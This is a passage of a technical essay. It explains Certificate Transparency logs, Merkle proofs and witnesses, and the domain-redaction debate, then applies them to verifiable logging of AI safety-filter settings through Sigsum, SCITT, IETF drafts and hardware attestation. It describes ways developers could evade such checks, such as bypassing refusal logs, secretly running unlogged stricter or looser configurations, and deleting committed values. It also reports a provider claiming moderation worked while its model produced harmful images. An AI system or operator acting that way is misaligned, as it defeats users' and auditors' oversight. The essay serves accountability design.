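2. The log checks that the signatures lead back to a CA it recognises, which keeps out spam, and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCT into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
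4. The operator adds a batch of new entries to the log, combines all the entries into a single hash, and signs that hash together with the time and the number of entries. The result is called a signed tree head.

A CA can't escape blame for a bad precertificate by claiming that it never issued the final certificate, because a bad precertificate counts as a bad certificate. The log must also keep the whole chain of signatures, so anyone can see which CA was responsible.

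The SCT lets a website start using its certificate before the operator has updated the log, so a false certificate can work for a time without appearing there. Version 2.0 puts the maximum at twice the merge delay, because the operator may take the full delay to add the entry and may then show readers a tree head that is itself one full delay old. With a delay of 24 hours, a false certificate could go unseen for two days.

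### A tree with four entries

The single hash in a tree head comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Real logs use SHA-256, but its values are too long to work with on paper. Suppose instead that a toy log gives each certificate a two-digit hash and combines a left-hand hash x with a right-hand hash y by this rule:

node(x, y) = the last two digits of 7x + 3y

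The log's entries are certificates for a bank, a shop, a hospital and a newspaper, with the hashes 14, 52, 81 and 37.

```
          12
        /    \
      54      78
     /  \    /  \
   14   52  81   37
```

The hashes 14 and 52 give 54, because 7 × 14 + 3 × 52 = 254, which ends in 54. In the same way, 81 and 37 give 78. Combining 54 and 78 then gives the root, 12.

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Suppose someone has the hospital's certificate, whose hash is 81, and the signed root, 12. The log sends two more hashes, 37 and 54, and the check goes like this:

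1. Combine 81 and 37, which gives 78.
2. Combine 54 and 78, which gives 12.
3. Compare the result with the signed root.

They match, so the certificate is in the log. A false certificate with the hash 82 would have given 85 in the first step and 33 in the second. The person checking doesn't need to see the other three certificates.

Someone could easily cheat with the toy rule by finding another number that gives the same root, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256. Real logs also add one byte before hashing a certificate and a different byte before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

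A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the root on Monday, when the log had only three entries. The hospital's hash had no partner yet, so the log combined it directly with 54, and the root was 21. On Tuesday, after the newspaper's certificate arrives, the root is 12. The log sends the reader 54, 81 and 37:

1. Combine 54 and 81, which gives 21, Monday's root.
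2. Combine 81 and 37, which gives 78.
3. Combine 54 and 78, which gives 12, Tuesday's root.

The hashes 54 and 81 represent the first three certificates, and both roots depend on them. If the operator had swapped the shop's certificate overnight, it could not feasibly have found a set of SHA-256 hashes that led to both roots.

Proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to a proof. An inclusion proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to record what AI agents do on a person's computer, and reports proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes) for 10,000 entries.

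### Browsers and domain owners

A log doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and CAs had little reason to submit certificates until browsers began to require it. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency* documentation, Chrome has required logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. The requirement began in January 2015 with extended validation (EV) certificates, for which CAs make extra checks on the buyer. *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) set a target of October 2017 for extending it to all certificates, but the Chrome team later postponed the date. Apple has a similar policy, and Firefox followed in 2025.

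Chrome checks for SCTs when it validates a site's certificate. If they are missing, the visitor sees a full-page warning that the connection isn't private. Chrome's policy doesn't treat issuing an unlogged certificate as misissuance, but few customers would pay for a certificate that produces this warning. CAs now also face direct requirements. DigiCert (2026) announced that from 1 June it would log every public website certificate, including test certificates, because of Google's rules for the CAs that Chrome trusts.

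The browser checks only that a certificate has the right SCTs, so a false certificate passes if the CA has logged it. The domain owner is the obvious person to notice that it is false, and someone has to. Owners can use a monitor, a program that downloads every new log entry, looks for their domains, and checks that the entries produce the signed root. Smaller companies usually pay for a service that does this. An owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate can ask the CA to revoke it, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that has behaved badly enough.

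### Symantec

In September 2015, Google found in the logs an EV precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. It came from Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. Staff there had created it as a test, and it was valid for one day. It was in the logs because, nine months earlier, Chrome had started requiring EV certificates to be logged.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. There is no sign that anyone used these certificates in an attack, but outsiders could show that Symantec's first report was incomplete without access to its records.

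Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of a log-monitoring company, found another batch of unauthorised Symantec certificates in the logs. Google and Mozilla then decided to phase out their trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year, and Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in 2018.

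### Split views

A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different readers. Suppose the toy log's operator wants to help someone impersonate the hospital, using the false certificate with the hash 82. The operator shows the victim a tree containing the false certificate, with the root 33, and shows the hospital's monitor the original tree, with the root 12. Both get valid inclusion proofs, and later consistency proofs will also work, as long as the operator keeps showing each of them the same history.

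In 2013, Laurie and colleagues described the logs as "untrusted" and wrote that readers could catch a split view efficiently by comparing roots. In the toy example, the victim and the hospital would have to compare their signed tree heads to discover that both cover four entries but have different roots, which proves that the operator cheated. Certificate Transparency Version 2.0 instead advised treating each log as a trusted third party, and described gossip, the method for comparing tree heads, as "an active area of research and not defined here".

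Browsers never adopted gossip widely, partly because it threatens privacy. A browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user has visited. A malicious log operator could also give each browser a slightly different tree head and use it to recognise the browser later, which is why the specification limits how often a log may sign a new tree head. Gossip may also fail during the attacks it is meant to detect, since an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection might block the messages.

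Someone who holds an SCT for a certificate that is missing from the log has evidence against the operator, but publishing it would reveal their browsing. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that lets them prove, without revealing the certificate, that the operator left out one it had promised to include.

In practice, Google did much of the checking itself. Chrome used to require an SCT from at least one Google-run log. It dropped this rule in April 2022, a year after it began auditing SCTs (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*). In these audits, some copies of Chrome send SCTs to Google, which checks that the certificates are in the logs. Browsers also commonly require SCTs from more than one log, so a CA can hide a false certificate only if several log operators cooperate.

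Witnesses are a more general solution. A witness is an independent party that keeps a log's latest tree head and works as follows:

1. The operator sends the witness a new tree head, along with a consistency proof from the one that the witness signed last.
2. The witness checks the proof and refuses to sign if it fails.
3. Otherwise, it countersigns the new tree head and stores it in place of the old one.
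4. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting histories, so readers don't have to contact each other. Witnesses also need little storage or computation, because they keep only one tree head per log and don't examine the entries.

Suppose readers require signatures from k of n witnesses. To get two conflicting tree heads accepted, the log operator needs k signatures on each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses, a split view therefore requires at least one dishonest witness if readers require three signatures, and at least three if they require four. So far, witnesses seem to be more common in newer logs for software than in logs for certificates.

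### A broken promise and a newer kind of log

The best-documented failures involve reliability more than deceit. In March 2025, two of DigiCert's logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, had availability problems for more than a week. DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, reported that error rates had returned to normal, but that Chrome's audits were still finding many certificates that had valid SCTs but were missing from the logs. Chrome retired both logs from 14 April and stopped counting SCTs they issued after that.

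In the meantime, Chrome counted those SCTs as proof of logging, although a domain owner searching the two logs would not have found the certificates. The audits caught this because they compared the SCTs websites presented with the contents of the logs. Checking only that each new tree head was consistent with the last would not have revealed the problem, because an entry the operator never added doesn't break a consistency proof.

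Many operators have since moved to static logs, which are cheaper to run. Older logs compute each proof on request, whereas a static log publishes the tree as files called tiles, each containing up to 256 hashes, and readers compute the proofs themselves. A full tile never changes, so any web cache can store and serve copies. For a log with a billion entries, a reader needs about four tiles, or 32 kilobytes, to construct a proof of 960 bytes. The most widely used design also removes the merge delay, because the operator adds the entry before returning the SCT.

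Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues more certificates than any other, helped develop this design. In 2025 it announced that its older logs would stop accepting entries in November and shut down by the end of February 2026. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an unfinished July draft from the internet standards body IETF, goes further and would build the proof of logging into the certificate itself.

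### Why companies wanted to hide domain names

Certificates are public, but they can contain information that companies would rather keep private. A log entry for secretserver.secretdivision.example.com reveals that the server exists. From 2014 to 2017, CAs and browser makers argued over whether a log could hide part of the name, which they called redaction. This debate is the closest precedent for logging confidential AI settings.

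Hall (2017) argued for redaction on behalf of Entrust and other CAs in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*. Companies didn't want attackers to learn the layout of their internal networks from the logs, and makers of cameras and other connected devices didn't want to reveal where the devices were or how many they had sold. A new domain name in a log could also reveal a product before its launch.

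A company could avoid the logs by running a private CA, but it would then have to install that CA's certificate on every device that used its network, including contractors' devices. It could also buy a wildcard certificate for *.example.com, which covers every name directly under example.com without listing them. Hall worried that companies would then copy the same private key onto hundreds of servers.

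Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which summarizes the arguments on both sides, casts doubt on some of these benefits. Server names leak in other ways, so hiding them in the logs might only slow an attacker down. Redaction also wouldn't hide a manufacturer's sales, because the number of certificates in the log would stay the same.

### Four ways to redact a name

Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, lists the designs that the IETF's working group had considered by late 2016. For a server called top.secret.example.com, they would have worked like this:

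| What the log shows in place of "top" and "secret" | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Question marks | The owner can't tell which server the certificate is for |
| A plain hash of each part | Anyone can guess common names |
| A salted hash, with the salt in the log | Anyone can still guess, because the salt is public |
| A salted hash, with the salt only in the finished certificate | The owner needs the certificate to check the name |

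An attacker could guess the input to the plain hash and check the guess, as with an unsalted commitment to a threshold. The hash also covered an identifier for the website's key, but this didn't prevent guessing because the identifier was in the log too. Manger (2016) pointed out that if a company used eight-digit customer numbers as names, an attacker could try all 100 million in seconds.

Guessing also had a legitimate use. An owner who saw an unexpected entry could hash all the names the company used and look for a match. *Certificate Transparency: Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017) kept the plain hash for this reason, but asked whether a salt would be better. A secret salt would stop attackers from guessing, but the owner couldn't check names either and would have to rely on someone to open the entry.

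*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* proposed putting a commitment to the hidden part of the name in the log and the opening in the certificate, so a browser visiting the site could check that the two matched. This would probably have met the technical requirements, but by then most of the dispute was about policy.

### Why browsers refused

In *Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016), Google's Ryan Sleevi set out what Chrome might accept. Chrome could ban redaction or allow it without limits, but unlimited redaction would let a CA log a certificate for "*.?.com", which could belong to almost anyone. A compromise would have let companies hide only the parts of a name below something like secret.example.com, so they would have to set aside a section of their domain for confidential servers. Sleevi worried that without this requirement, redaction would become the default and hide real mistakes.

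Two months later, Chrome responded in *Name Redaction* (Sleevi, 2016) that redacted certificates would not meet its policy. It was open to reconsidering if someone could resolve the objections.

Symantec offered redaction to its customers anyway, and their choices suggest that Sleevi was right to worry. Ayer found in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that Chase Bank had redacted the certificate for the public website choosemyreward.chase.com, which Chrome then blocked. United Airlines had done the same but replaced its certificates in time. Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs also had redacted certificates for sites that were probably public. Ayer partly blamed Symantec's instructions, which mentioned only late in the text that browsers "may" display warnings.

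The hardest objection to answer was about what a domain owner could do about a suspicious entry. Suppose the owner of example.com finds a certificate for "?.example.com" that nobody there remembers ordering. Only the CA and whoever ordered it know the full name. If the CA needs the customer's permission to reveal it, an attacker who ordered the certificate can refuse. But if the CA doesn't need permission, someone who briefly gains control of the domain could use the process to uncover a legitimate company's secret names.

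Sleevi also argued, in *Recourse for domain owners who discover unknown certificates issued to their domain* (2016), that the CA shouldn't decide whether to revoke a certificate, since it might cite its own privacy policy and refuse. Hall later proposed that each CA publish a procedure for such inquiries, under which it would check that the person asking controlled the domain and contact the original customer. But the CA would still settle any dispute between them, even though it might have made the mistake itself.

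Redaction could also be undone. Stradling and Messeri warned that anyone who comes across the full certificate can submit it to a log, whose operator can't remove it later. Mozilla's summary adds that some CAs had issued certificates for names containing spaces or other forbidden characters, and that outsiders could not detect such errors in a redacted name.

The working group moved redaction out of the main specification in 2016. Stradling and Messeri's separate draft expired in July 2017, and Entrust and others tried unsuccessfully to revive the idea in November. Companies that want secrecy still use wildcards or private CAs. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* guidance also describes settings that let a company keep a certificate out of the logs, but then only the company's own members will trust it.

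### What a secret filter rule lacks

Google could identify the false Symantec certificate because it could read the log entry and knew which certificates it had ordered. If the developer logged a salted hash of the sedative rule, outsiders would see only 64 characters. Even if they could read the rule, they wouldn't know whether it was the right one. Unlike a domain, which has an owner independent of the CA, a filter rule belongs to the developer that logs it. The man with the screenshot has an interest in the rule but doesn't know what it should contain.

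A secret rule also has no equivalent of the browser. Chrome receives the certificate before it loads the page, so it can refuse one that has no SCT. A chatbot's user receives an answer without the rules that produced it, so the user's device has nothing to check. Some devices can refuse to send data to a server unless its software is in a log, but this requires evidence from the server's hardware. Commercial pressure is also weaker. CAs log their certificates to keep their customers' websites working in Chrome, and no company has similar power over the largest AI developers. A regulator or a very large customer could perhaps require logging.

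The redaction dispute suggests that such a condition should also limit what developers may hide. Chase redacted a public website when Symantec gave it the choice, and a developer with the same choice might hide harmless settings along with sensitive ones. The rules would also have to give someone else the power to order the developer to open an entry.

A Merkle tree would work as well for commitments as for certificates, and some logs already store only hashes. If the developer had logged its commitment on 20 February and witnesses had countersigned the tree head that day, the man could prove in June that the commitment was at least that old. But if staff had added an exception on 1 March and never submitted it to the log, nothing in the log would reveal it, and his chatbot would have kept answering despite the missing entry.

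## Public logs that record only hashes

Certificate Transparency logs contain whole certificates, so companies that wanted to keep a server's name secret had to ask for redaction. Some newer logs store a file's hash and a signature but never receive the file itself. Whoever made the file decides who may read it. An AI developer could put its daily commitments in a log like this without publishing any of its settings.

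### Sigsum

Sigsum is a free, open-source project for logging signed checksums (a checksum here is just a file's hash). Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the people and programs involved. In outline, they work like this:

1. A submitter hashes a file, signs the hash and sends it to a log.
2. The log adds an entry, and witnesses countersign the new tree head after checking that the log has only grown.
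3. The submitter collects the inclusion proof and the countersigned tree head, and distributes them with the file.
4. A verifier, such as a program that installs updates, checks the proof and rejects the file if it fails.
5. A monitor watches the log for signatures by a particular key and raises an alarm if the key's owner didn't expect one.

An entry is 128 bytes and consists of the checksum, the signature and a hash of the signer's public key. The log operator never sees the file. According to an early Sigsum design document, the log also hashes whatever the submitter sends before storing it, so that people can't easily use the log to publish their own messages.

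Sigsum's design assumes an attacker who has stolen the signer's key and taken over the log. It counts as secure if a monitor can find every signed checksum that a user's software would accept. To defeat it, the attacker would also need to control enough witnesses. Sigsum logs don't promise to add an entry later, so a submitter has to wait for the entry itself, which took up to ten minutes in the early design. Without such promises, the failure that ended DigiCert's two logs, valid promises with no corresponding entries, can't occur.

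Sigsum's first policy for real use, included in its tools as "sigsum-generic-2025-1", relies on two logs and three witnesses. Three separate companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to include more independent witnesses.

Rudberg's examples are releases of ordinary software, such as the encryption tool age. Anyone can download age, so a monitor that finds an unfamiliar checksum can look for the matching file. With a secret filter rule, the monitor can do little more than count the commitments. Counting still exposes a developer that commits to all 101 possible thresholds and later opens the convenient one. If outsiders accept only commitments signed with one published key, all 101 will be in the log under that key.

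### SCITT

The IETF has a more general architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes its three parts. A signed statement is anything an issuer wants to put on record about a product, together with the issuer's signature. A transparency service checks the signature, applies any further conditions it has set, and adds the statement to a log. It then returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that anyone can check without contacting the service. If a statement is too large or too sensitive to hand over, the issuer can sign and register only its hash.

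The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It is a Proposed Standard, the lower of the two levels on the IETF's standards track, which means it has passed public review and has IETF consensus. A companion specification, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), defines the messages that software exchanges with a transparency service. In late August 2026 it was waiting for the IETF's editors to prepare it for publication. One of its examples registers a file's SHA-256 hash and the web address where the file is stored, but a developer with a secret rule would have to leave out the address.

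SCITT could suit AI settings better than Sigsum because several issuers can make statements about the same subject. The developer could register the hash of its input filter on 3 March, and a government tester could register a statement that it had inspected the filter with that hash. The man with the screenshot still couldn't read the filter, but he would have the tester's statement as well as the developer's.

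However, a receipt doesn't prove that a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that issuers may register some statements and withhold others, so they want readers to reject any statement without a receipt. This works for software updates, where the reader has a file to reject, but the man had no such file, only a chatbot's answer.

### Two drafts about AI records

Sigsum and SCITT don't specify what an AI company should log. Two proposals from August 2026 are meant to fill this gap. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months. The IETF hasn't adopted either as a standard, and it asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. The "Standards Track" label on one draft's cover page reflects only its author's intention. Neither draft names an AI developer that uses its format.

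*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a record of every request that an AI system refuses. The proposal responds to an incident in January 2026. According to Kamimura, Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check the claim.

In Kamimura's scheme, the system creates an ATTEMPT record when a request arrives, before any safety check. It later adds exactly one outcome, which is DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for an answer or ERROR for a technical failure. An auditor can then check that the totals agree:

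ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

Suppose the log has 1,000 attempts, 40 refusals, 955 answers and 4 errors. One request has no outcome, so either the system is still working on it or a record is missing. A company must log the ATTEMPT first, so it can't wait to see how a request turns out before deciding whether to log it.

But a server that bypasses the log creates no ATTEMPT, so the totals still agree. Kamimura acknowledges this and leaves the problem to other mechanisms, such as remote attestation. A log of refusals can prove that a company refused some requests but not that it answered no others, which was what mattered with Grok.

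Each ATTEMPT contains a plain hash of the user's prompt. The man could find his record by hashing the exact text of his question, but so could anyone who guessed that text. Kamimura suggests restricting and rate-limiting searches of the log. A random salt, returned to the user with the answer, would probably protect people better, and the man could still use it to find his record.

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a register of the AI systems that an organisation runs. Some fields are public, such as the system's purpose and whether a human oversees it. Others appear only as salted commitments, and the organisation can open a single field for a single reader. This is close to what a configuration log needs, although Reilly had a different use in mind. One of the draft's privacy rules forbids prompts in the register, even as commitments. The rule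 seems to be about what users type, but taken literally it would also exclude system prompts.

Reilly warns that many fields have few possible values. Whether a system handles sensitive data, for example, is almost a yes-or-no question. The salt protects such a field until someone opens it, but a reader who collects many openings can infer information that the register doesn't otherwise reveal. Similarly, a lawyer who had seen the last thirty thresholds could make a good guess at the current one.

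Under the draft, organisations should address omissions by publishing a signed statement, at least every quarter, of what the register is supposed to cover, how they look for systems that belong in it, and which gaps they know about. This won't reveal an unregistered system, but if one is discovered later, it will contradict what the organisation signed. Reilly advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence, such as payments to AI vendors. Outsiders have less evidence about a developer's own filters, and the best they could do is probably to test the chatbot regularly for unexplained changes.

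### A configuration log on day 17

Suppose the developer in the sedative case started a configuration log on 15 February, so 3 March is day 17. Just after midnight each day, the developer commits separately to its prompt, threshold, list of blocked terms and routing rule, and combines the four commitments into one daily root. It adds this root to a log with five witnesses, and readers require signatures from at least three of them.

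Two-digit numbers can again stand in for real hashes. The trees use the toy rule from the certificate example, in which node(x, y) is the last two digits of 7x + 3y. A commitment covers the item's number n, a salt s and a value v:

commit(n, s, v) = the last two digits of 11n + 7s + 3v

The item's number is there so that the developer can't open a commitment to one item as if it were another. Reilly includes the field's name in each hash for the same reason. The developer's private record for day 17 looks like this:

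| Item | n | Salt | Value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 83 | 25 | 67 |
| Threshold | 2 | 46 | 70 | 54 |
| Term list | 3 | 19 | 8 | 90 |
| Routing rule | 4 | 53 | 61 | 98 |

The 70 represents a threshold of 0.70, and the other values are two-digit hashes of longer texts. The four commitments give a root of 89:

```
          89
        /    \
      31      24
     /  \    /  \
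   67   54  90   98
```

In this small example, the developer is the log's only customer. The log already has sixteen entries, and its root is 45. Adding the new entry gives 7 × 45 + 3 × 89 = 582, so the new root is 82.

In June, the man asks for the threshold that applied on 3 March. These are all the values that change hands:

| Date | From | To | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Developer | Log | Day 17, root 89, developer's signature |
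| 3 March | Log | Witnesses | Tree head (17 entries, root 82), consistency proof (89) |
| 3 March | Three witnesses | Log | Signatures on the tree head and the time |
| 3 March | Log | Developer | Countersigned tree head, inclusion proof (45) |
| June | Man | Developer | Request for item 2 on day 17 |
| June | Developer | Man | Salt 46, value 70, path (67 and 24), signed entry for day 17 (89), inclusion proof (45), countersigned tree head (82) |

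The man then does four calculations:

1. commit(2, 46, 70) = 54
2. node(67, 54) = 31
3. node(31, 24) = 89, the developer's root for day 17
4. node(45, 89) = 82, the root that the witnesses signed on 3 March

If the developer had claimed that the threshold was 0.60, the same steps would have given 24, 41 and 59, and 59 doesn't match the root of 89. (With toy numbers, though not with SHA-256, the developer could cheat by changing the salt to 36.)

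The man now knows that the developer had committed to a threshold of 0.70 by the start of 3 March. He also has 67, the commitment to the prompt, but he can't learn anything from it without the prompt's salt. With real hashes, he would receive less than two kilobytes of data, even from a shared log with a billion entries.

The example leaves out the classifier's version. In a real log, the developer should commit to it along with the threshold, because a threshold of 0.70 means little unless the man also knows which classifier produced the scores.

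### What attackers learn from the timing

The developer commits to all four items every day, including unchanged ones, and gives each a new salt. If it logged only changes, each new entry would show attackers that something had changed and that attacks that had failed before could be worth retrying. Reilly's example is a burst of records about suspended systems, which would reveal an incident before the company had announced it. The draft's remedy is to add entries on a fixed schedule and fill in unused fields.

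Other parts of the draft conflict with that advice. A revision record contains commitments only for the changed fields, so an attacker would learn that the threshold had changed, but not whether it had gone up or down. The operator must also publish a new signed hash of the register immediately after an incident. That makes sense for a register meant to keep customers informed, but for a log of filter settings, keeping to the schedule would be better.

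A fixed schedule still leaves some clues. The log shows only the daily root, so outsiders can't count the items behind it. But a fifth item would make the path in an opening one hash longer, so the recipient could tell that the developer had added a layer, unless the developer had included dummy items from the start. An entry that arrives three hours late suggests that something went wrong. Attackers can also look for changes in the chatbot's answers, which a log can't hide.

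### An emergency change

A daily entry also misses any change that is made and reversed between one midnight and the next. Suppose that at two in the afternoon on day 17, staff find that the filter is blocking hospital pharmacists. They raise the threshold to 0.90 while they investigate, and put it back to 0.70 at eight in the evening. The entries for days 17 and 18 both contain 0.70. If the man asked his question at three, the developer can open the entry for day 17 and every calculation will come out right, even though the threshold that applied to him was 0.90.

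A version counter would help here. The software that distributes the settings would add one to the counter with every change. The developer would commit to the counter as a fifth item rather than publishing it, because a public counter would show attackers how often the settings changed. If day 17 began with version 41, the afternoon's changes would be versions 42 and 43, and the entry for day 18 would contain 43. The man could have both counters opened, see that there had been two changes, and ask for version 42. For this to work, each entry must also cover every version used since the last entry.

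Even then, the log doesn't fix the contents of version 42 until midnight, four hours after staff replaced it, so someone could alter the file before then. Hourly entries would shorten that period. A more serious problem is that the counter registers only changes made through the proper software. If an engineer edits a live server by hand at two in the afternoon, the counter stays at 41.

A stricter approach is to make unlogged settings unusable. Sigsum has released a tool, sign-if-logged, that uses a hardware security key to sign data only if it is already in a log. If the servers loaded only settings signed by this key, staff would have to log the new threshold before using it. Waiting up to ten minutes for the witnesses would be acceptable in most emergencies.

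An extra entry in the middle of the afternoon would reveal the emergency, but the developer could avoid this by adding an entry every ten minutes whether or not anything had changed. That comes to 52,560 entries a year, or about 6.7 megabytes at Sigsum's 128 bytes each, which is a trivial amount of storage. However, the developer controls the servers and could switch off the signature check, and nobody could tell from the log.

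### A second configuration for some users

Suppose the developer blocks requests from auditors and paying customers that score above 0.70, but blocks requests from free accounts only if they score above 0.90, and logs only the stricter configuration. The log's entries and counter will still be in order, and an auditor who tests the filter will find that its behavior is consistent with the log.

The developer could be required to return a configuration identifier with every answer. On day 17 this could be the daily root, 89, which the server would sign together with the time, the question and the answer. Without the signature, the man could have invented the identifier himself. The same root could go in the optional field that Kamimura's records have for the policy applied to a request.

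If the server returned a root that wasn't in the log, the man would have proof of an unlogged configuration. If the developer logged both configurations, outsiders could count them and ask why there were two. The method would also cover honest cases, such as testing new settings on a few users, because each version would have its own root. But a dishonest server could still apply the threshold of 0.90 and return 89.

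The identifier would still tie the developer to one account of what happened. In June, the developer couldn't claim that the man had been in a test group with different settings, because he would have its signed statement to the contrary. If a former employee or a court later uncovered the second configuration, that statement would be evidence that the developer had made a false claim about the answer he received. Showing that the server used the settings behind 89 requires evidence from the hardware.

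Identifiers also help attackers if they differ between accounts. Someone with ten accounts could compare their identifiers to find out which accounts the developer had restricted more tightly. To prevent this, the developer could return a freshly salted commitment to the root, so that every identifier looked different, and open it only in a dispute. But then ordinary users couldn't compare identifiers to find out that they were being treated differently. A reasonable compromise might be to use plain identifiers for differences the developer has announced, such as those between free and paid accounts, and salted ones for restrictions on suspicious accounts.

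### When the developer won't open an entry

The developer can still refuse the man's request in June, and it might have a decent reason, since he could post anything it opened for him. Reilly tries to discourage this by having the organisation sign each disclosure together with the recipient's name, so that a leaked copy can be traced. But the man could leave out the signed document and post only the path, the salt (46) and the value (70). Anyone could check these against the log, and his name wouldn't be attached. The developer should therefore assume that opening an entry for one person may open it for everyone, which is a small risk for a threshold it has since replaced.

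Reilly also allows an organisation to destroy a value and its salt and log the deletion. The commitment stays in the register, but nobody can open it again. This is meant to comply with privacy laws that require companies to delete personal data, but a developer facing a complaint could misuse it to destroy evidence. Since thresholds and term lists shouldn't contain personal data, an auditor would have good reason to suspect any such deletion, particularly one made after the complaint.

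Holding the salts in escrow is a partial remedy. The developer would deposit each day's four salts and four commitments, since the log contains only the root, and the trustee could check that the commitments lead to that root. A trustee who has nothing else can't read the prompt or the term list, which makes the arrangement easier for the developer to accept. But how much the salt is worth later depends on the item:

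- Threshold: the salt is enough. With 46 and the deposited commitment, 54, the trustee can try all 101 values and find that only 0.70 fits. This also means that the trustee effectively knows the threshold all along.
- Prompt: the salt allows people to check a leaked copy, if there is one and it is exact.
- Term list: the salt is useless if the developer has destroyed the list, because there are far too many possible lists to try.

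The trustee also can't tell whether a salt is genuine without the matching text, so a developer could deposit random numbers and nobody would notice until the dispute. For everything except the threshold, the developer would have to deposit the text too.

SCITT can be used to ensure that the trustee checks each deposit the day it arrives, because a transparency service can set conditions for registration and must record them in its own log. The service could refuse any daily root that lacked the trustee's signed confirmation that it held a matching opening. If a developer stopped making deposits, a gap would then appear in the log the next morning, months before anyone had reason to complain.

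## Attestation that the recorded software is running

Commitments and logs can't expose a server that applies a threshold of 0.90 but returns the identifier of a logged configuration with a threshold of 0.70. Remote attestation is meant to address this with a signed statement from the machine's own hardware about the software it has loaded. The developer doesn't hold the signing key, so it can't produce the statement itself.

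### Measure, sign, compare

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its operating system and the staff who run it. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Isolation keeps secrets in, but for checking a developer's claims the useful feature is attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that comes down to three steps:

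1. Measure: when a program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. Sign: on request, the TEE puts the measurement into a short document, along with any data the program wants to add, and signs it. The chip maker or cloud provider vouches for the signing key.
3. Compare: the person who receives the document checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one they expected.

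The third step is the difficult one, because a genuine signature on an unfamiliar measurement doesn't show which program the machine is running. To recognize the measurement, the user has to build the program from its published source code and measure it, or trust someone else who has.

The program can tie the attestation to a single conversation by including a hash of the question and the answer in the data it adds. The man with the screenshot would then have a signed document linking his question, the dose he was given and the filter software on the server. He would have to save it in March, because a developer that produced such a document in June might have rerun the old software on the old question.

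### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 as a way to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process by itself. Apple's aim was privacy, since it wanted to show that its own staff couldn't read what users sent to its servers. But the system also joins attestation to a public log, which is what a record of safety configuration would need. It works roughly like this:

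1. Apple builds a software release for its servers and adds the release's measurements to an append-only public log.
2. Each server's hardware attests to the release it is running and to an encryption key that belongs to that server.
3. The iPhone checks the attestation and encrypts the request to that key only if the measurements are in the log.
4. Researchers download the released software, confirm that it matches the log and look for faults.

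The iPhone lets a server read a request only if the server's software has been logged, much as Chrome requires website certificates to be logged. Apple therefore can't direct one user to a special server without logging what runs there. Apple also writes the iPhone's software, so users still have to trust that the phone makes the check.

Apple promised to publish every production image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the software update was already available. Later in 2024 it released the source code of some components, along with tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac. Much of the software comes as compiled code, which is easy to match against a logged hash but much harder to understand. Publishing images would also expose secret filter rules, because anyone could extract a list of blocked terms from them.

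The approach was still in use in late 2026. In November, the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compared a new OpenAI service to how Apple processes Siri requests in the cloud.

Apple's log covers releases but not requests or answers, which the servers are designed to delete once they have replied. If two logged releases are live on the same day, the log alone can't show which one handled a particular question. The log also leaves out instructions that arrive with a request. The measurement would cover the sedative rule if it were part of the server software, but not if an app on the phone added it to each question.

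### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues had a less famous kind of developer in mind, such as someone who runs an AI agent as a bot on Telegram and claims that it has a guardrail (a safety filter). Users can't check the claim, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts. Proof-of-Guardrail therefore separates the guardrail, which is public, from the agent, which stays private:

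1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a public wrapper program and loads this into an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, which measures it.
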